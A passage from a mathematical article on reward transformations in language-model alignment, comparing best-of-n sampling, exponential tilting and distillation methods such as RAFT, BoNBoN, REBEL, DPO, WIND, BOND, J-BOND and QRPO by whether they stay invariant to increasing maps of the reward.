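Here $u$ is the paper's name for the transformed reward, not a quantile. An answer 4 points below the comparison gets about −4.02, one 4 points above it gets −0.02, and one 8 points above it gets −0.0003. The transformed reward is almost a straight line below the comparison, while above it, further increases in the original reward add little.

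The paper gives an example of why this might help. Suppose people would prefer one answer to the comparison answer 99% of the time, and a second answer 99.9% of the time. With the raw reward and $\beta$ = 1, the exponential tilt raises the odds of the second answer against the first by a factor of 10. With the transformed reward, the factor is 1.01. If the comparison answer is already good, readers would hardly notice the difference between the two, and a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

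Like $\log F$, the log-sigmoid reward is the logarithm of a probability of winning. In $\log F$, the opponent is a random answer from the reference model, and the higher score always wins. In the log-sigmoid, the opponent is a single chosen answer, and people sometimes pick the lower score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Because the lower score can win, the log-sigmoid still depends on the reward's scale. It also needs the comparison answer to cancel the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which $\log F$ does automatically.

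For helpfulness, the researchers set the comparison at the 85th percentile of the reference model's scores, which they estimated from 64 answers per prompt. For harmlessness, they used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the comparison. In tests with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at the same KL divergence.

*InfAlign* also uses $F$ to convert each score to its quantile, then applies a chosen function to the quantile before running ordinary reinforcement learning. Leaving the quantile unchanged gives the win-rate optimum, and taking its logarithm gives the target of best-of-n distillation.

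The best function depends on how people will use the finished model. Suppose a service draws four answers from the trained model and shows the best one. A bad answer then does little harm, because the selection step will probably discard it, and a small chance of an excellent answer is worth more than it would be with a single draw. According to the paper, $\exp(10F)$ works well here. This function is nearly flat for most of the ranking and steep at the top, the opposite of the logarithm.

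The situation reverses when an attacker repeats a harmful request and keeps the worst reply. One bad answer in four is then enough to do damage, so the reward should be steep at the bottom. For this case, the paper recommends $-\exp(-10F)$. The logarithm is closer to that shape than plain $F$ is, and it also gives better results in the paper's worst-of-n calculations.

The researchers tested these functions on a PaLM 2 model, with a larger model as the judge. They report best-of-4 win rates up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summaries than the best competing method. The gain was up to 5% against an attacker who keeps the worst reply. So the logarithm that best-of-n applies is a reasonable default for a model that answers once, but a poor one if the answers will go through another round of selection.

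In the same paper, the researchers scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a helpfulness reward model and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points lay well away from a straight line, and by different amounts. No single transformation of the raw score could therefore have straightened all the plots, but ranking the answers separately for each prompt does.

### Why the two methods can agree on long answers

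*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* proves that best-of-n and the exponential tilt become nearly the same for long outputs, which seems to contradict much of this. Applying a nonlinear increasing function to the scores changes the tilt but not best-of-n, so if the two are close beforehand, it is hard to see how they could still be close afterwards.

The theorem assumes that the model generates m *tokens* (words or pieces of words), drawing each one independently from the same distribution, and that the reward for the text is the sum of fixed rewards for its tokens. It also assumes that the number of candidates grows with the length as $n = \exp(m\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the KL divergence allowed per token. Under these conditions, the KL divergence between the two methods' outputs, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

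The proof relies on averages becoming predictable in long texts. Almost all long answers from the reference model have nearly the same reward per token, and the share that exceeds any higher level shrinks exponentially with length. When the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, the best one has almost the same reward per token as answers from the exponential tilt with the same KL budget. The paper also proves that any model that stays within this budget and earns nearly the same average reward as the tilt must be close to the tilt, so best-of-n is close to it too.

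The theorem assumes that the total reward is a sum over tokens, which already fixes the reward's curvature. The exponential of that total, for example, is not a sum over tokens. Best-of-n is the same for both rewards, but the theorem doesn't cover the exponential reward or the tilt it produces.

Some nonlinear changes to the reward are harmless. When a strictly increasing, concave function transforms the average reward per token, spreading answers over several reward levels gains nothing. The new tilt therefore reaches the same level as before, once $\beta$ is adjusted to keep the same KL budget.

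A steep bend in the other direction, such as making the score the exponential of the total, gives a vastly higher score to a long answer that is slightly better per token. The best use of the KL budget is then to write extraordinary answers some of the time and ordinary ones the rest of the time. Best-of-n doesn't do this, so it differs from the best use of the budget however long the text is.

The theorem also describes a limit that real systems don't approach. With $\delta$ = 0.01, a 1,000-token answer requires about 22,000 candidates, and a 2,000-token answer requires nearly 500 million. A divergence that is negligible per token can still become noticeable when added up over the whole answer.

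With a fixed n, the methods still differ slightly. Rewards that add up over many independent tokens roughly follow a normal distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the largest possible gain in average reward is then $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. At the KL divergence of best-of-16, this maximum is 1.92, and best-of-16 gains 1.77, or 92% of it. The rewards of its winning answers also vary only about half as much as those of answers from the tilt.

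Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the theorem to models whose next token depends on a fixed window of preceding tokens. They still require the reward to be a sum of local terms. A penalty for repeating words fits this requirement quite well, but a grade for a mathematical solution fits it badly because one wrong digit can invalidate an otherwise correct one.

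They also find that, in the continuous case, the two methods agree exactly for a single output, without any limit, only if the raw reward is already $\log F$, up to a constant and a multiplier. That condition may explain a puzzling result in the 2024 paper, which compared the two methods on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL divergence between the methods stayed at or below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. The rewards in that experiment were logarithms of random probabilities. If the researchers drew those probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 before rescaling them, the rewards had almost exactly the shape required for agreement.

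Real reward models have no such guarantee, so we have to rely on measurements. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived a way to estimate the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence, without assuming that rewards add up. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to this limit, while models trained with PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. On those tasks, replacing the raw reward with $\log F$ therefore lowered the average raw reward only slightly compared with the best possible at the same KL divergence.

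## Which methods that train on selected answers keep the invariance?

The simplest way to distil best-of-n is to run it on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winners. Other methods filter the answers differently or also train on the losers. A method keeps the invariance if it uses the scores only to rank answers to the same prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats three steps. The current model generates n answers to each prompt in a batch, a reward model picks the best one, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning makes that answer more likely. Meta used the same procedure, under the name "rejection sampling", for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) still describes it, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt.

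Fine-tuning minimises the average negative log-probability of the winners. If $\pi_n$ is the best-of-n distribution and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, then

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + H(\pi_n)$$

The last term, the entropy of the winners' distribution, doesn't depend on the model, so training minimises the forward KL divergence. This averages over answers from the target, whereas the reverse KL divergence uses answers from the trained model.

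The scores are used only to choose which answer enters the training set. Applying any strictly increasing function to them, even a different one for each prompt, gives the same training set and, with the same random seed, the same model.

This is true even if training falls well short of its target, as it did for Dong and colleagues. In the continuous case, two perfect rounds with n = 32 would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. Their starting model's answers had an average reward of 0.77, and picking the best of 32 raised that to 3.43. After about ten rounds of training with n = 32, the model's own answers averaged only 2.29.

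The scale can still affect when training stops. Dong and colleagues stop when the average reward levels off, so a transformation that flattens high scores could end training sooner. Running a fixed number of rounds avoids the problem.

Reinforcement learning can require adjustments to the scores that fine-tuning on winners does not need. Dong and colleagues trained two reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons, and had to subtract 4.82 from one model's scores and 14.4 from the other's so that rewards would start near zero in reinforcement learning. Meta's team also trained Llama 2 with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found it important to standardise the scores first, partly to balance them against the KL penalty.

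Reusing answers from earlier models is a common addition that can break the invariance. Meta's team at first selected only from the latest model's answers, but one version then got worse at rhyming, so later rounds also used top answers from earlier models. The selection still depends only on order if one reward model scores the whole pool. If the older answers keep scores from an older reward model, a difference in scale between the two reward models could determine which answer is selected.

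The other addition is an optional KL penalty in RAFT, which Dong and colleagues subtract from each reward before ranking:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose two answers have rewards of 2.0 and 1.5 and log-ratios of 8 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Subtracting $\beta$ times the log-ratio from each reward gives totals of 1.2 and 1.4, so the second answer wins. If all rewards double, the totals become 3.2 and 2.9, and the first answer wins. With the penalty, the method is invariant only to adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt.

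### One threshold for every prompt

A developer can keep every answer whose score exceeds a threshold, or the top fraction of all answers in the batch, instead of the best answer to each prompt. Dong and colleagues call the second option "global ranking". In their version, the model writes one answer to each prompt, and only the highest-scoring share goes into the training set.

Suppose that the model writes four answers to each of two prompts. The answers to prompt A score 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and those to prompt B score 0.5, 1.2, 2.5 and 3.8. Now add 2 to every score for prompt B:

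| Rule | Kept with the original scores | Kept after adding 2 to B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer to each prompt | A's best, B's best | A's best, B's best |
| Every answer above 3.5 | A's best, B's best | A's best, B's best two |
| Top quarter of all eight answers | A's best, B's best | B's best two |

The answers have the same quality in both columns, but the top-quarter rule drops prompt A from the training set. Neither filter is invariant to this mild change, although even the exponential tilt is. Because reward models are trained only on comparisons within a prompt, Dong and colleagues call comparisons across prompts "meaningless" and mainly rank within each prompt. They note, however, that global ranking uses samples more efficiently.

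Both filters can still select the same answers after a strictly increasing map that is the same for all prompts. The top fraction needs no adjustment, because the map preserves the order of the whole batch. The threshold has to be converted with the same map as the scores. If a developer replaces every score with its exponential but leaves the threshold at 3.5, five of the eight answers pass instead of two. Some developers raise the threshold from round to round, and they have to convert every value in the schedule.

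A threshold is safest when the reward is only pass or fail, because "pass" then means the same for every prompt. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) has a model write many solutions to mathematics and programming problems and fine-tunes it on the correct ones. The paper derives this method from expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that here alternates between weighting the samples by their chance of earning a high reward and refitting the model to the weighted samples. The weights are one or zero when the reward is pass or fail, but would generally depend on the size of the scores if the reward were graded.

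### Training on the best and the worst

Fine-tuning on winners discards the other n − 1 answers, and Gui and colleagues found that it learns little from the data. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst answer. It samples n answers from the reference model (8 in their experiments) and keeps the best, $y_b$, and the worst, $y_w$. It then measures how far training has moved the two apart:

$$h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}$$

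This gap is zero before training. The main part of the loss is $(h_\theta - T_n)^2$, where $T_n$ is a fixed target for the gap.

The target comes from the best-of-n factor $nF^{n-1}$. Under the best-of-n distribution, the gap is

$$h = (n-1)\big[\log F(y_b) - \log F(y_w)\big]$$

In the continuous case, $\log F(y_b)$ averages $-\frac{1}{n}$, as in the formula for the KL divergence, and $\log F(y_w)$ averages $-(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n)$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the $\frac1n$ and leaves

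$$T_n = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

The target is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. For n = 8, training should raise the odds of the best answer against the worst by a factor of about 76 million. The factor is so large because the worst of eight answers usually ranks near the bottom, and best-of-8 almost never selects an answer ranked that low.

Amini and colleagues give the reciprocal of this target in their summary of BoNBoN. The proof in the BoNBoN paper and the derivation above both give the target itself. For n = 8, the reciprocal would be 0.055, which would change the odds by only 6%, so implementing the method from the summary would leave the model almost unchanged.

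BoNBoN's target contains no reward, and once the scores have picked out the best and worst answers, the loss depends only on n and the probabilities that the two models give those answers. BoNBoN therefore keeps the full invariance, even with a different map on each prompt.

Gui and colleagues point out that the squared loss lets a model widen the gap between the best and worst answers by making both less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In practice, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the fine-tuning loss on the best answer, with a weight of 0.005 against 0.995 for the squared loss. These weights make the two losses contribute about equally.

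Gui and colleagues present best-of-n as the minimiser of both terms, but it does not minimise the second, the squared loss. Their theorem shows only that the gap equals $T_n$ on average, whereas the squared loss pushes every pair's gap towards $T_n$. Under best-of-8, the gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 8.6. For n = 2, the minimiser of the squared loss is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2F)$, up to rescaling, with an average loss of 1/3, compared with 1 for best-of-2. The difference is larger for n = 8, where best-of-8 has a loss of 74 and a tilt by $\exp(22.7F)$ has a loss of 9.

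The best-of-n distribution minimises the term for the winner, so this term pulls the model back towards that distribution. The combined target is therefore only approximately best-of-n. It still depends on the rewards only through $F$, so applying an increasing map to the rewards doesn't change it.

### Other losses on the same pair

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use almost the same squared loss, but replace the fixed target with the difference between the two rewards:

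$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,h_\theta - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ measures the change since the start of the current round, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The pair need not be the best and worst of a group. If the model fits this loss perfectly, it becomes the exponential tilt of the previous round's model, with $\beta = 1/\eta$. REBEL therefore has only the tilt's invariances, and $\eta$ is the parameter to retune.

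The three film reviews from earlier, with positive-sentiment probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, show the difference. Suppose that they are the candidates for one prompt, so n = 3, and that $\eta$ is 1. Both methods then train on C, the best review, and A, the worst:

| Form of the score | Gap that REBEL aims for | Gap that BoNBoN aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 3 |
| Probability times 40 | 19.6 | 3 |
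| Log-odds | 4.60 | 3 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)$, which depends on the scores only through which answer is labelled better. If that is always the higher-scoring answer, applying any strictly increasing map to the scores leaves the training data and the loss unchanged.

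But the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it never specifies how far apart the two answers should be. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, prove this for reward models trained on best-and-worst pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, which has the same form as DPO's. Without a limit on the size of the rewards, the solution runs off to infinity. With a limit, it approaches the following as n grows:

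$$\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{worst}}(y)} = (n-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{1-F(y)}$$

$P_{\text{best}}$ and $P_{\text{worst}}$ are the probabilities that $y$ is the best and the worst of n, and the right-hand side holds in the continuous case. The expression depends only on the quantile, so it has the full invariance, but unlike $\log F$ it rises more and more steeply towards the top of the ranking. Training with DPO on the best and worst answers therefore does not depend on the reward's scale, but it doesn't distil best-of-n.

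The invariance also depends on how the labels are produced. A developer who wants to imitate human annotators may draw each label at random, preferring the first answer with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_0)$. This breaks the invariance, even though the loss is the same as before, because the size of the scores now affects the data. Review C would beat review A in 62% of draws if the scores are probabilities, and in 99% if they are log-odds.

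### Repeated selection as a game

Yang and colleagues asked where best-of-n distillation ends up after many rounds. If each round simply replaces the model with its own best-of-n distribution, the model ends up giving only answers with the highest reward. Practical versions hold the model back by mixing in the reference model:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \big(\pi_t^{(n)}\big)^{\alpha_1}\,\pi_t^{\alpha_2}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2}$$

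where $\pi_t^{(n)}$ is the best-of-n distribution of the current model $\pi_t$, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are mixing weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this process converges to an equilibrium of a game between two copies of the model, where neither copy can raise its payoff by changing how it answers. Both copies answer the same prompt. Each copy's payoff is the logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as the other copy's, averaged over its answers, minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model. The first term is the familiar $\log F$, with the quantile measured against the other copy instead of the reference model.

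The logarithm is hard to estimate from a few samples, so their method, WIND (short for "win rate dominance"), removes it. The payoff becomes the plain win rate, and the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{W(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $W(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats an answer from $\pi^*$ itself. The reward model enters only through comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a tie. This gives WIND the full invariance, and $\beta$ keeps its meaning when the reward model changes, because a win rate always lies between 0 and 1.

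The two games have nearly the same solution when $\beta$ is small enough, but the proof is of little use for real language models. Its bound on the distance between the solutions shrinks only when $\beta$ is well below the reference model's probability of giving the best possible answer, which is tiny for long texts. Even in the paper's simulation, with 100 equally likely answers to each prompt, the bound at $\beta$ = 0.01 is about 308, although the distance can't exceed 2. The distance measured in the simulation was very small, which is better evidence that the approximation works, at least on small problems.

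WIND samples two answers to each prompt from the current model and compares them. It then fits the new model's unnormalised log-probability for the first answer to a weighted sum of the current model's value, the reference model's value and the result of the comparison. A single comparison is a noisy estimate of the win rate, but a squared loss averages out the noise over many pairs. The method resembles REBEL, but uses a win or a loss instead of the reward difference.

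In their language-model experiments, Yang and colleagues replaced the exact comparisons with PairRM, a model that evaluates two answers side by side. Such a model can output a 70% probability that the first answer is better, and WIND can use that number directly. Raising the probability to 90% then changes the target, even though the preferred answer is the same. Rounding each probability to a win or a loss would remove this dependence on its size, but would also treat a near-tie as a clear win.

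## Which methods that train on estimated quantiles keep the invariance?

Fine-tuning on winners and related methods use the scores to pick answers. Other methods give every answer a numerical reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, but compute it from the answer's quantile F. Nobody can compute F exactly for a language model, because it is a sum over every answer the reference model could write. Whether each method keeps the invariance depends on how it estimates F.

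### Estimating a quantile by counting

The simplest estimate comes from sampling M answers to the same prompt from the reference model and counting how many of them score no higher than the answer in question:

$$\hat F(y) = \frac{1}{M}\,\#\{i : r(x,y_i) \le r(x,y)\}$$

The estimate uses only comparisons between scores, so applying a strictly increasing map to the scores leaves it unchanged, even with M = 1. A small sample may make the estimate wrong, but the map doesn't change the error.

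With $M$ samples, the estimated quantile $\hat F$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{F(1-F)/M}$. For an answer in the middle of the ranking, that is 12.5 percentage points when $M = 16$ and 3.5 points when $M = 200$. Best-of-n magnifies the error by raising the quantile to the power $n - 1$. For an answer at the 90th percentile and $n = 16$, an error of one standard deviation changes the answer's weight by a factor of about 3.5 when $M = 16$ and 1.4 when $M = 200$. Sessa and colleagues give this sensitivity as one of their reasons for avoiding a large $n$.

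Estimated quantiles cause problems at both ends of the ranking. With M = 16 comparison answers drawn from the reference model, an answer at the 10th percentile loses to all of them 19% of the time. Its estimated quantile is then zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. At the top, every answer that beats all M comparison answers gets the same estimate of 1. If we also draw n candidates from the reference model, the best of all n + M answers is equally likely to be any of them, so the best-of-n winner beats every comparison answer with probability n/(n + M). With n = 16 and M = 16, half of the winners get an estimate of 1 and can't be distinguished from one another.

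Training averages over many answers, so random errors partly cancel. Suppose that a method applies some function $g$ to the estimated quantile. The average reward of an answer whose true quantile is F is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{M} \binom{M}{k} F^k (1-F)^{M-k}\, g(k/M)$$

This average depends on the scores only through F. A small M therefore distorts the shape of the reward but doesn't restore its original scale. If $g$ leaves the quantile unchanged, the average is exactly F for every M. Amini and colleagues show that for the logarithm, the average is always too low. It is minus infinity unless the software sets a floor for a count of zero.

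### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues train the model to minimise the reverse KL divergence to the best-of-n distribution. This is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_n(y)\big] + H(\pi_\theta)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the trained model. The first term rewards answers that best-of-n often selects, and the second discourages the model from always giving the same one. They also derive a simpler lower bound, $(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log F] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is KL-regularised reinforcement learning with $\log F$ as the reward. Models that they trained on the bound performed almost the same as models trained on the full objective.

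Before training, the method samples M answers to each prompt from the reference model and scores them. During PPO training, it scores each answer the model writes, compares that score with the stored ones, and passes PPO the result instead of the raw reward. This version therefore has the full invariance. Raising n requires no more samples, because n is only a number in the formula, and the training loop takes as long as ordinary PPO.

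To find out how many samples are enough, Amini and colleagues estimated the reward distribution for each of 5,000 prompts with M samples and again with 600. They compared the two estimates using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The test detected a difference for 6.14% of prompts at M = 5 and for none at M = 250, so they concluded that 250 samples were as good as 600.

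This is weak evidence of accuracy. Both sets of answers come from the same model and the same prompt, so the two underlying distributions are identical whatever M is, and every prompt that fails the test is a false alarm. At the customary 5% level, such false alarms should occur for about 5% of prompts when the sets are separate, and for fewer when the smaller set is part of the larger one. If the M answers are simply M of the 600, chance alone predicts the reported pattern quite well:

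| M | Prompts told apart in the test | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.14% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.02% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 1.14% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0% | 0.03% |

Five samples can locate an answer in the ranking to within 20 percentage points at best, yet they pass the test for 94% of prompts. With 250 samples, the estimated quantile is still typically off by about 5 points somewhere along the ranking.

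In a more informative training experiment with n fixed at 10, the trained model's rewards and win rates generally rose with M, the number of samples per prompt. But 32 samples per prompt were already competitive, and generating them took ten minutes on one GPU. Rough quantile estimates therefore seem good enough for small n.

### A fitted curve brings back part of the scale

For their summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues added a step. They estimated $\log F$ from 200 samples and then fitted a smooth curve to the estimates by least squares:

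$$\log F \approx -a\,e^{-bx}$$

Here $x$ is the raw reward, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. The curve is meant to make the reward smooth and continuous. It also solves the problems at both ends of the ranking, because it never produces the logarithm of zero and still distinguishes between answers that beat all 200 samples. But the trained model's reward now depends on the raw reward, through a curve with a fixed shape.

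Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change the rewards if the developer refits the curve. Suppose each score $x$ becomes $cx + d$, with $c$ positive. The counts stay the same, so the curve has to reach the same heights at new horizontal positions. Replacing $b$ with $b/c$ and $a$ with $a\,e^{bd/c}$ achieves this exactly, so the best fit gives every answer the same reward. If each prompt has its own curve, this holds even when $c$ and $d$ differ between prompts.

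Bending the scores is different, because no choice of $a$ and $b$ can undo it. Take the three film reviews with positive-sentiment probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, and suppose that they lie at the 20th, 60th and 90th percentiles. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw the curve exactly through A and B and read off the quantile that it implies for C:

| Form of the score | Quantile of C according to the curve |
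|---|---|
| Probability | 0.67 |
| Probability minus 0.5, times 40 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds | 0.86 |
| True quantile | 0.90 |

For n = 21, switching the scores from probabilities to log-odds multiplies the target odds of C against B by about 144. A curve fitted to 200 points should have a smaller error than one drawn through two, but it depends in the same way on whether the scores are probabilities or log-odds.

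The curve is exactly right only if the reference model's rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a longer upper tail. Taking the exponential of both sides gives $F = \exp(-a\,e^{-bx})$, the formula for that distribution. Rewards may resemble a Gumbel distribution on one scale, but they generally won't after a nonlinear change to the rewards.

Extreme scores also behave differently than they do in theory. An extremely high score is harmless because the curve levels off at zero, but an extremely low score gets an enormous penalty. On the log-odds curve in the example, a score of −20 would receive a reward of about −55,000, whereas the lowest nonzero count among 200 samples gives $\log(1/200)$, or −5.3. Amini and colleagues suggested that their objective may be less sensitive to outliers, but with the curve this holds only for high outliers.

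The version of variational best-of-n in the summarisation experiment is therefore invariant to shifts and positive rescaling, but not to other increasing maps. GRPO's standardisation gives roughly the same invariance. We can't tell from the experiment whether full invariance helps.

The strength of optimisation in that experiment is also unclear. The paper gives n = 100 and describes $\beta = 0.05$ as equivalent, but by its own formula, $n = 1/\beta + 1$, a $\beta$ of 0.05 corresponds to n = 21, and n = 100 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.01.

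### BOND

BOND (best-of-n distillation), from Sessa and colleagues, uses both directions of the KL divergence. The forward divergence penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-n would give, and tends to produce a model that spreads itself too widely. The reverse divergence penalises the model for giving answers that best-of-n would avoid, and can make it collapse onto a few safe ones. BOND minimises a weighted average, the Jeffreys divergence, usually with equal weights:

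$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_n)$$

The forward half is fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, which reads nothing from the scores except which answer won. For the reverse half, the gradient is

$$-(n-1)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\left(\log F(y) - \tfrac{1}{n-1}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

leaving out the small correction for repeated answers. This is the usual update of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with $\log F$ where the reward would normally be.

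In their first experiments, Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarise news articles, with a reward model that judges whether the article supports the summary. They estimated each quantile from 16 reference answers during training and used 32 to measure the forward and reverse divergences. For n = 4, 8 and 16, training on an equal mixture of the two reduced both, while training on either one alone did not reduce the other well. The mixture also raised the average log quantile about as much as the reverse divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone.

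The paper's description of this algorithm sets the reward to the estimated quantile, but its derivation and a later passage use the logarithm of that quantile. The two rewards have different targets, though the invariance holds for both because they are computed from counts.

Counting estimates quantiles separately for each prompt, even though similar prompts may have similar rankings. Sessa and colleagues therefore also tried learning the quantiles with a second language model, initialised from the reference model. It takes a prompt and an answer and predicts the probability that a fresh reference answer would score no higher. They trained it as a yes-or-no classifier, using one fresh reference answer per prompt to determine the label. In a test with n = 8, BOND reached similar divergences with this model as with counting.

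A learned quantile model keeps the full invariance even if it makes systematic mistakes, such as overrating long answers. Its inputs are texts and its labels are comparisons, so, unlike a curve fitted to the raw reward, it doesn't use the raw scores as inputs or labels.

Some of the paper's suggested alternatives would lose part of the invariance. One assumes that each prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution and calculates the quantile from the mean and standard deviation, which is invariant only to shifts and rescaling. Another is quantile regression, which predicts the score that separates, say, the top 10% of answers from the rest. It would keep the invariance if its predictions were perfect, because the 90th percentile of the transformed scores is the transformed 90th percentile. In practice, the predictions have errors, and training measures those errors in the units of the raw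 score.

### Reaching a large n by repetition

A large n requires many samples per prompt for the forward half of BOND. Repetition avoids this. The probability that a best-of-n winner ranks no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^n$, because all n candidates must rank no higher. If we draw n such winners and keep the best, the probability becomes

$$\big(F(y)^n\big)^n = F(y)^{n^2}$$

so best-of-n applied to best-of-n is best-of-n². After t rounds the result is best-of-$n^t$, and ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-1,024.

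Iterative BOND keeps an *anchor*, a model that starts as the reference model, and trains another model towards the anchor's best-of-n distribution. After a set number of steps, the trained model becomes the new anchor. Sessa and colleagues updated the anchor every 1,000 steps with n = 2 and n = 4. The average reward and log quantile kept rising, whereas they levelled off in ordinary BOND with n = 4, 8 or 16. At a given KL divergence from the reference model, iterative and ordinary BOND reached about the same log quantile.

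In the continuous case, the KL divergence of best-of-$2^t$ is $t\log 2 - 1 + 2^{-t}$, so once t is large each perfect round adds about 0.69. Repetition spreads the drift that comes with a large n over many small steps, but doesn't avoid it. It also preserves the invariance, because a round that starts from the same anchor and uses only comparisons ends with the same model on every scale, and that model is the anchor for the next round.

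### J-BOND

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, is iterative BOND with n = 2. For each prompt, it samples only one answer from the trained model and two from the anchor.

The forward half fine-tunes on the better of the two anchor answers. The reverse half needs the quantile of the trained model's own answer, but a count out of two can only be 0, ½ or 1. Sessa and colleagues replace its logarithm with a simple rule:

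$$r_{\text{J-BOND}}(y) = \begin{cases} -\log 16 & \text{if } y \text{ scores below both anchor answers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They choose the number 16 so that the reward is right on average for an answer in the middle of the anchor's ranking. An answer at quantile F loses to one anchor answer with probability $1-F$ and to both with probability $(1-F)^2$. If the penalty is $\alpha$, the average reward is $\alpha(1-F)^2$. Setting this equal to $\log F$ at F = ½ gives

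$$\frac{\alpha}{4} = \log\tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha = -4\log 2 = -\log 16 \approx -2.77$$

Away from the median, the two rewards differ:

| Quantile F | log F | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

J-BOND's reward is concave, like $\log F$, but it never falls below −2.77, whereas $\log F$ has no lower limit. Best-of-2 makes an answer at the 1st percentile 0.02 times as likely as it is under the anchor, while the optimum of J-BOND's reverse half makes it about 0.13 times as likely. Very bad answers are therefore roughly six times as likely after a round as they would be under best-of-2. This matters for the conjecture about reward hacking, which rests partly on how strongly $\log F$ discourages bad answers. The forward half's target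 is still exact best-of-2, so the combined method lies somewhere between the two.

Both halves depend only on which responses score higher than others, so J-BOND is fully invariant. It also subtracts a penalty for departing from the anchor, which developers can strengthen with a further KL term. This penalty preserves the invariance because J-BOND weighs it against a reward that is always 0 or −2.77, so its relative strength is the same for every reward model. RAFT's optional KL penalty breaks the invariance because RAFT weighs it against raw scores.

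At every step, the anchor moves a small fraction of the way toward the trained model's parameters (2% in the main experiments). This is smoother than replacing the anchor periodically, and it led to less drift for the same reward. But without separate rounds to count, a J-BOND model doesn't correspond to any definite n.

Sessa and colleagues also ran variational best-of-n on a Gemma model, for n from 4 to 512. They used J-BOND's two-sample reward there too, arguing that estimating quantiles in advance for millions of prompts would have taken too much computation. This keeps the invariance but changes the target a great deal when n is large. With true quantiles, the target for n = 512 gives answers that average 0.2% from the top of the ranking. With the two-sample reward, which is almost flat near the top, they average about 1.5% from the top, roughly what best-of-66 would give.

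### QRPO

The exponential tilt contains a normalising constant, which makes the probabilities sum to one. REBEL avoids this constant by training on pairs of answers, since the constant cancels when one answer's log-probability is subtracted from the other's. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) introduces QRPO, which instead uses the quantile as the reward, so the constant is easy to calculate.

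With raw rewards the constant is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's answers, and a few rare answers with very high scores dominate that average. If rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1, a usable estimate would take more than $10^{40}$ samples per prompt. The quantile, in the continuous case, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the constant is the same for every prompt and every reward model:

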